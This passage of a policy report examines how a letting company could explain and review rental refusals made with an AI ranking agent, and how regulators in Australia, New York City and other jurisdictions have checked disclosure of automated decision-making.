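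The result supports only the claim that, with this version of the agent and these rivals, an income above the threshold would have made a recommendation much more likely. It doesn't prove that income decided the original run, which happened once and may have depended on something else. To show that income mattered most, the company would have to test the other facts too. Mayne and colleagues criticise changing one fact at a time because it misses facts that matter only in combination. For example, a modest income might count against someone only if they are also new in the job.

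A scorecard would not need such a test, because its reasons follow directly from the fixed points it assigns. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with more complex models: methods that rank the factors behind a single prediction gave stable results but could not reliably diagnose what had gone wrong in an agent's multi-step work.

The first row of the table shows that the agent recommended this applicant in almost a third of runs on an unchanged file, so the refusal was partly bad luck. A scorecard would not vary this way. Such variation is probably common near the cut-off. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, put 191 borderline job applications through the same screening three times. When two AI agents, one for each side, discussed the application, 28 of the 191 passed in some runs and failed in others with one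 model, and 21 did with another. A company that knows its agent's recommendations vary like this has a good reason to have a person review every applicant near the cut-off before it refuses them.

The 20 runs on unchanged files can be reused for every applicant, but testing one more fact for one person takes another 20 runs. If one ranking of 280 files costs $2, that comes to $40. Testing five facts for each of the 269 people whom nobody considered would take 26,900 runs and cost $53,800, which is hard to justify for ten flats. The company can run the test for anyone who asks. For letters that it must send unasked, as in Colorado, it can test its most common reasons on a sample of files and stop giving any reasons that fail.

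Its reply to this applicant might read:

> We did not offer you a flat. Our software ranked your application fourteenth of 280, and our manager did not open it. Your income was a main reason. The software recorded it as $3,000 a month from your payslip, and we prefer at least $3,150 for this rent. We reran the software 20 times on your application, and it recommended you 6 times. When we changed only your income, to $3,200, it recommended you 15 times. The result also depended on who else applied, and partly on chance. The software's notes mention your short time in your current job, but we could not tell whether that made a difference. The software also used your references and a tenant score of 71. You can tell us if any of this is wrong, and you can ask for the decision to be reviewed by Maria Keane, who took no part in it.

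### A review that could change the result

The applicant writes back that their employer pays every two weeks. That makes 26 payslips a year, so $1,500 each time comes to $3,250 a month. The agent had doubled one payslip. The applicant could correct the figure only because the letter showed it.

The reviewer should have the authority to offer a flat and should not be the manager who ran the letting round. The letter should name the reviewer, so that somebody is answerable for the outcome. Similarly, according to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a law that authorises automated decisions must nominate a natural person as the decision-maker.

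The review can go in this order:

1. The reviewer reads the letting policy, the applicant's documents and their letter. They also read four other files from the same round, including at least one from someone who got a flat, with names and ranks removed.
2. The reviewer puts the five in order and writes a sentence about each.
3. Only then do they see the agent's ranking, its notes and the log, and look for where their own view departs from it.
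4. They decide, and record why, including any change of mind after seeing the ranking.

The comparison files matter because the applicant was refused relative to other applicants. On its own, the applicant's file would look good, as most of the 280 probably would.

Hiding the ranking at first matters because people tend to adopt a recommendation once they have seen it, as the experiments on hiring and radiology showed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova that makes the problem look worse, in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. A reviewer working blind will sometimes miss something the software detected, such as a date that doesn't match, but showing the ranking at the third step solves most of this problem.

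Reading five files at five minutes each and spending ten minutes on the log takes 35 minutes per review, so twenty requests would take about 12 hours. A time limit is reasonable, but someone has to decide what happens when it runs out. In the experiment described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to check whether a court case met a list of requirements, and the software marked any they hadn't finished as satisfied. That is harmless in a simulation, but in a real review of a refused tenant, an unfinished check should go to a colleague and not count as a confirmed refusal.

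None of this helps if the company has already let all ten flats. It could send its refusals before it signs the last lease and hold that flat for a week, which would cost about $240 in rent and keep one successful applicant waiting. If it won't do that, the remedy it can honestly offer is the next suitable flat, and the letter should say so.

### Correcting the error for everyone else

If the agent had mistaken another person's eviction for this applicant's, the error would affect only this applicant, and the reviewer would only need to correct the file. But the agent may also have doubled the payslips of other applicants who are paid every two weeks, which the reviewer can check in the log. Suppose that 60 of the 280 applicants sent such payslips, that the agent converted 38 correctly and doubled 22, and that nine of those 22 applicants actually earn more than $3,150.

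The company should correct all 22 figures and then run the ranking again. If it corrected only the figure of the applicant who complained, that person would move ahead of others who had the same error but hadn't complained. Anyone who now comes near the top ten gets a human review without asking, and a letter explaining what went wrong. People who already have a lease keep it. The company can use the version entries in the log to see how far back to check earlier rounds. To prevent a repeat, it can do the conversion with a line of ordinary code instead of the language model.

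A good review would also check whether the error affected some groups more than others, since people with hourly jobs are probably more likely to be paid this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for such differences. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills but different cues to gender and race, and had models estimate a salary for each. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in every set-up, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

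It is hard to predict which group such gaps will favor. Karvonen and Marks found that models preferred to interview women. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), whose title gives its result, includes a test in which models scored a rental application with the income, credit score and references held fixed. The tasks, models and prompts all differed, so a landlord can't rely on any of these results and has to test its own agent.

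### What the log costs

Storing the log is cheap, but it means the company holds the bank statements, payslips, references and court records of 400 people, 390 of whom it turned down. A thief who got hold of the log would have most of what they need to impersonate these applicants. The log also contains remarks by previous landlords, who may not have expected anyone to keep their comments, and a minute-by-minute account of how the manager works.

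Keeping only the facts the agent extracted would have failed here, because the extracted fact was "$3,000 a month" and only the payslip showed that it was wrong. A better compromise is to keep everything for as long as an applicant can still ask for a review, with access for a few named people, and then cut the file down to what the law requires. In Colorado, that means keeping compliance records for three years, and these need not include anyone's bank statement. The company could still delete a few things on the first day, such as the full text of documents the agent opened but never used, provided the log records that it opened them.

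Tamper-evident logs seem to conflict with people's rights to have data corrected or erased, but a company can handle both kinds of request without changing existing entries. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends logs to which software can only add entries, covering every decision, action, plan and message between agents. To correct a figure, the company can add an entry with the right one and leave the old one visible, since a reviewer needs to see it. To allow deletion, it can keep each applicant's documents outside the log, encrypted with a separate key. Destroying that key makes the documents unreadable and leaves the log intact.

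A privacy regulator might still object that the company is collecting a great deal about many people for the sake of the few who will complain. That is a good reason to limit the agent's wider searches, but a much weaker reason not to keep what the agent did look at, because the company had already judged that information good enough to refuse someone a home. If keeping it for a few more months is too risky or expensive, the company should use a scorecard, which needs far fewer records.

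## What regulators and auditors have found so far

The letting company's log could show what happened to one applicant, but most outsiders checking compliance can only read a website. Regulators, researchers and state auditors have done such checks in Australia and New York City and found little disclosure, though a website search cannot show how often the lack of disclosure is unlawful.

### Twenty-three Australian agencies

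In October 2025 the OAIC looked at whether Australian federal agencies tell the public that they use automated decision-making (ADM). It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

The reviewers wanted to know whether a member of the public could find out about automated decision-making with fairly simple searches. They first identified 64 statutes that allow officials to use computer programs to make decisions, and traced them to 23 agencies. For each agency, they read the website, the AI transparency statement and the plan for publishing information under the Freedom of Information Act, and searched for phrases such as "automated decision". They also looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews, but did not ask the agencies.

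The new duty to disclose automated decision-making in privacy policies had not started, so the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) applied an older duty under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they follow when they make decisions about the public, and the OAIC considers automated decision-making to be one of those practices.

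| Result | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that it uses ADM | 4 | 17% |
| Did not disclose it, but outside evidence suggested that it does | 2 | 9% |
| Neither disclosure nor outside evidence | 17 | 74% |

The last row combines nine agencies that did not mention ADM with eight that mentioned it, for example in a data strategy or corporate plan, without confirming that they used it. The figure in the middle row may be slightly too low, because the OAIC's agency-by-agency results record outside evidence for three agencies that did not disclose, which would be 13%.

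The 17% may understate compliance, because an agency may have legal authority to use ADM and never use it. If only the six agencies in the first two rows use it, four of the six disclose it, or 67%, and the rate falls to 17% only if all 23 use it. The review's findings are not enough to narrow that range, and the OAIC was careful not to assume that agencies that disclosed no ADM use were hiding it.

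One agency's case shows how automation can go undisclosed without any intent to conceal it. The agency said in its AI transparency statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but the reviewers found that its online portal calculates fees automatically. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI, but someone who read only the statement could easily conclude that the agency automated nothing.

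The four agencies that did disclose were the tax office, the welfare agency Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. Each did something well. For example, Veterans' Affairs listed the services where it may use ADM and the laws that permit it, and the tax office published an easy-to-read case study. But the OAIC judged that none of the four was clear about how it used ADM. It also found no published policy or guidelines on ADM at any of the 23 agencies. One agency referred to such a policy in its transparency statement, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website.

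The agencies have a partial excuse, because when the OAIC did the review, it had not told them in its own guidelines to disclose ADM under the publication scheme. By May 2026 the OAIC was consulting on an amendment to make clear that they should. Its research found that 86% of Australians think government should publicly report on any technology it uses to inform decisions.

In New South Wales, the state Ombudsman surveyed public bodies and published a compendium of their ADM systems. A survey can find systems that no website mentions, but only if the person who fills it in recognises the software as ADM, and few officials would think to list a spreadsheet that ranks callers. The state's Information and Privacy Commission did a desktop review of the AI and ADM use that agencies had documented in their information guides and privacy plans. Comparing an agency's survey response with its public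 documents would reveal more than either alone, because if the agency had reported a system to the Ombudsman, its omission from the documents could not be explained as non-use.

### The privacy sweep of 2026

The OAIC's next check could lead to penalties. In January 2026 it began reviewing the privacy policies of about 60 organisations that collect personal information in person. IAPP's *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns* lists six sectors: rental and property businesses, pharmacies, licensed venues, pawnbrokers, car rental companies and car dealerships. In the OAIC's *Privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight*, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said that people asked for personal information in person often lack the information they need to make an informed decision.

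Crotty (2026), in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*, reported the findings for the property trade. Privacy policies commonly used ambiguous or legalistic language and poorly explained how businesses collected information in person and what they did with it. One estate agent's policy mentioned collecting information through "conversations [with] our representatives" but not that the agent collected it at open houses, or why. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Privacy policy not just for online data*, reported that pharmacies' policies also had room for improvement.

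Neely noted on 2 December that the Commissioner had said a significant proportion of the organisations did not comply. The next day the OAIC announced its first infringement and compliance notices. None of this concerned automated decisions, because the duty to describe them applied only from 10 December.

The proportion is a poor estimate of how common these problems are among Australian businesses in general. The OAIC chose organisations by size and location and paid particular attention to high-profile and high-risk ones, including some that had already suffered a data breach, which is a sensible way to find problems.

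The OAIC could use the same method for the new duty. If the letting company published the vague specimen notice, which says "automated tools" "help us process your application", a reviewer could fault it without knowing anything about the agent, much as the OAIC faulted the estate agent's "conversations". But the reviewer could not tell whether the informative specimen's claim that the agent "cannot search the web or social media" was true. A sweep of policies therefore puts more pressure on organisations with unclear notices than on those with clear but inaccurate ones.

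### Who published a bias audit in New York City

New York City's hiring law has a longer record because employers have had to publish bias audits since July 2023. By that September, Fleischer-Black had found five companies' published results through searches and tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

The best-known count comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), for which student investigators searched employers' websites for audits and notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* lists 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%) among 267 employers. Across the wider group of 391 employers in *Null Compliance*, there were 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

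The paper's title refers to a problem like the one in the Australian review. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they need not publish anything if it does not. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have one that it does not weigh heavily enough for the law to apply, or may have a covered tool and be failing to disclose it. These cases look the same on a website, so the researchers called an empty result "null compliance" rather than a violation.

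Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit, while an industry report they cite found that more than 98% use hiring software. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall in audits, because software that only stores and sorts applications would not meet the law's definition.

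#### Why so few published

PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives several reasons for the low disclosure. The final law covers fewer tools than the original proposal did, and employers have wide discretion over whether their tools count. Many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, so they lack the data for an audit. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants who weren't told about a tool have little reason to complain.

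Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Some employers that post no audit on their websites therefore don't use the tools, in some cases because of the law. A count of published audits would not show this effect.

Other employers may have withheld audits because the results were unfavorable. Most of the audits the researchers located met the federal rule of thumb, an impact ratio of at least 0.80. But they cited forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below that ratio, and inferred that employers tended to publish good results and withhold bad ones. An audit that shows bias could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to break the law than to publish the audit.

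This kind of selection can mislead anyone who treats the published audits as a representative sample. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and half fail with a ratio below 0.80. If employers publish 10 of the 50 passing audits but only 1 of the 50 failing ones, the pass rate among published audits is 91% (10 of 11), while the true rate is 50%.

### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for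 employers* (2026).

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that auditors reviewed 32 companies the department had already checked and found 17 possible breaches it had missed. The department had found one. Reviewing the same companies twice is a much stronger method than a web search because it allows an estimate of how much the first review missed. If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about one in 18. However, the auditors called them only potential breaches, and a company may have more than one, so these numbers do not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

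The audit also makes the supposed legal advice look rational. Local Law 144 allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe as much as $44,000. If the chance of detection were one in 18, the expected fine would be about $2,400. The real chance of detection is lower because the department has to pick the company first. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 might help a rejected applicant sue, and a single discrimination claim could cost far more than $2,400.

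The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and RiskTemplate expects the department to start looking for breaches instead of waiting for complaints. Nobody can yet tell whether the recommendations have changed what employers publish.

The Comptroller has since examined the city's use of AI in its own agencies. City & State (2026) describes criticism that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That record is hard to interpret because the agencies do the counting, and it could come from more tools, better reporting or both. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. Unlike a count of audits, the study could provide evidence on whether people are better off.

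### Canada, California, Brazil, China and South Korea

Canada's published impact assessments are easier to check than a privacy policy because departments answer the same long list of questions for every system. Readers can compare the answers and find contradictions, as on the form for the employment insurance tool. But the number of published assessments means little without knowing how many systems needed one. Each department decides whether its system is in scope, so a missing assessment could mean that the system was exempt or that the department didn't comply. A missing audit from a New York employer is ambiguous in the same way.

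California's rules have produced no penalties because, like Colorado's, they do not apply before January 2027. South Korea is generally holding off on fines under its AI Basic Act, but its privacy law has given people a right to an explanation since March 2024.

In Brazil, the clearest results have come from courts, such as the 2024 ruling for a driver removed from a ride-hailing app. A lawsuit can establish what one person was owed, using evidence that an outside reviewer would not see. But people who sue are unlikely to be typical, and a company that expects to lose may settle before the court rules.

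An entry in China's register proves that a provider filed a description of its algorithm, but not that the provider answers requests for an explanation. The number of filings therefore measures the regulator's reach over platforms and is little evidence of whether providers honor the rights in Article 24.

It would be useful to know how many people in each of the three countries asked for an explanation, how many got an answer on time and how many results changed. The articles that create the rights to an explanation do not require organisations to report these figures, but a regulator could ask the largest lenders, employers and platforms for them each year. This would take little work if they already log requests.

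The clearest penalty came under the oldest of these duties, when the student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million. That sum covered other complaints about the company's lending as well as its bad refusal notices.

### No agent among them

None of these inquiries examined an AI agent. Regulators in Australia, California and Colorado could not yet have done so under the new duties, and South Korea's privacy regulator was still finishing its guidance on agents in December 2026. The closest case is probably the Canadian report generator for foreign worker applications, but the department assessed its own system.

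The methods used so far would reveal only part of what the letting company's agent did.

| Method | What it would show about the letting company | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the privacy policy | Whether it describes the agent clearly | Whether the description is true |
| Surveying the company | Any software the company recognises as ADM | Software it forgets or conceals |
| Reviewing the same companies twice | How often the first inspector missed a breach | Companies that neither inspector chose |
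| Reading a published assessment | Answers that contradict each other | What the agent has started doing since |
| Reading the agent's logs | Every source it used, and which files the manager opened | Why the model ranked one person above another |

Only the logs would show that the manager opened 11 of 400 files, or that the agent read court records for 28 of the 280 people with complete applications. A sample of logs might not be enough. If an inspector picked 20 of the 280 people at random, there would be an 11% chance that none of the 28 were included. The agent opened a social media page for one applicant, and the chance of that person being in the sample would be 7%.

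The inspector should therefore ask for a count of every tool call across the whole round, grouped by source, and compare it with the notice. This takes little work if the log is structured. It also avoids handing over 400 people's bank statements, since the inspector needs only the names of the sources. Submitting applications from invented people would test the rest of the notice, including whether the email about a missing payslip arrives and allows the promised 14 days.

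### Whether disclosure duties work

Only four of 23 Australian agencies disclosed their use of ADM under a publication duty that already applied, and none explained it well. In New York City, about one employer in 20 published an audit under a law written specifically for hiring software. The published audits were probably the flattering ones, and they measure only differences by race and sex. Critics can therefore make a strong case that disclosure duties impose costs on honest organisations and give the public a distorted picture, while others disclose nothing. On this view, the money would do more good if regulators tested the software themselves.

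Defenders reply that these duties may look like failures because nobody has tried to enforce them properly. The OAIC had not told agencies that the publication scheme covered automated decision-making. New York's department relied on complaints from people who had no reason to know that a tool existed, and it overlooked most of the possible breaches in the companies it reviewed. The newest duties have only just begun.

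Weak enforcement explains much of the missing disclosure, but not all of it. Better enforcement can deal with an employer that plainly uses a covered tool and publishes nothing, or with a policy too vague to inform anyone. It can do much less where the organisation decides whether the law applies to it. A New York employer that gives a software score the same weight as an interview may lawfully disclose nothing, and an inspector would have to establish how its managers really weigh the two before alleging a breach. The thirteen recommendations to the department cannot change that, because it follows from the city's definition of a covered tool.

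American credit law requires a lender to send a notice when it refuses someone, whether it used a scorecard, an agent or a loan officer. An applicant who gets no notice has evidence of a possible breach, and a regulator can compare the notices with the lending records. Colorado's act ties the duty to the use of software, so a refused tenant who hears nothing can't tell whether the landlord broke the law or didn't use software.

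Where a law does depend on the use of software, it would help to follow the OAIC's first recommendation to agencies, which is that every agency with authority to use ADM should publish whether it does. If organisations had to answer either way, anyone could spot a missing answer without an inspection, and a false "no" would be much harder to defend than an omission. Landlords, lenders and employers above a certain size could give the same one-line answer on their application forms. This would not stop a determined liar, but most of the silence in these inquiries probably comes from organisations that never had to consider the question.

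Australia will be the first good test of whether enforcement makes disclosure laws work. The OAIC now has a specific disclosure duty to enforce and a method for checking privacy policies in bulk, and it has shown that it will issue notices. If it repeats its sweep in a year or two and most policies still leave out software that the organisations are known to use, defenders of disclosure will no longer be able to blame a lack of enforcement.
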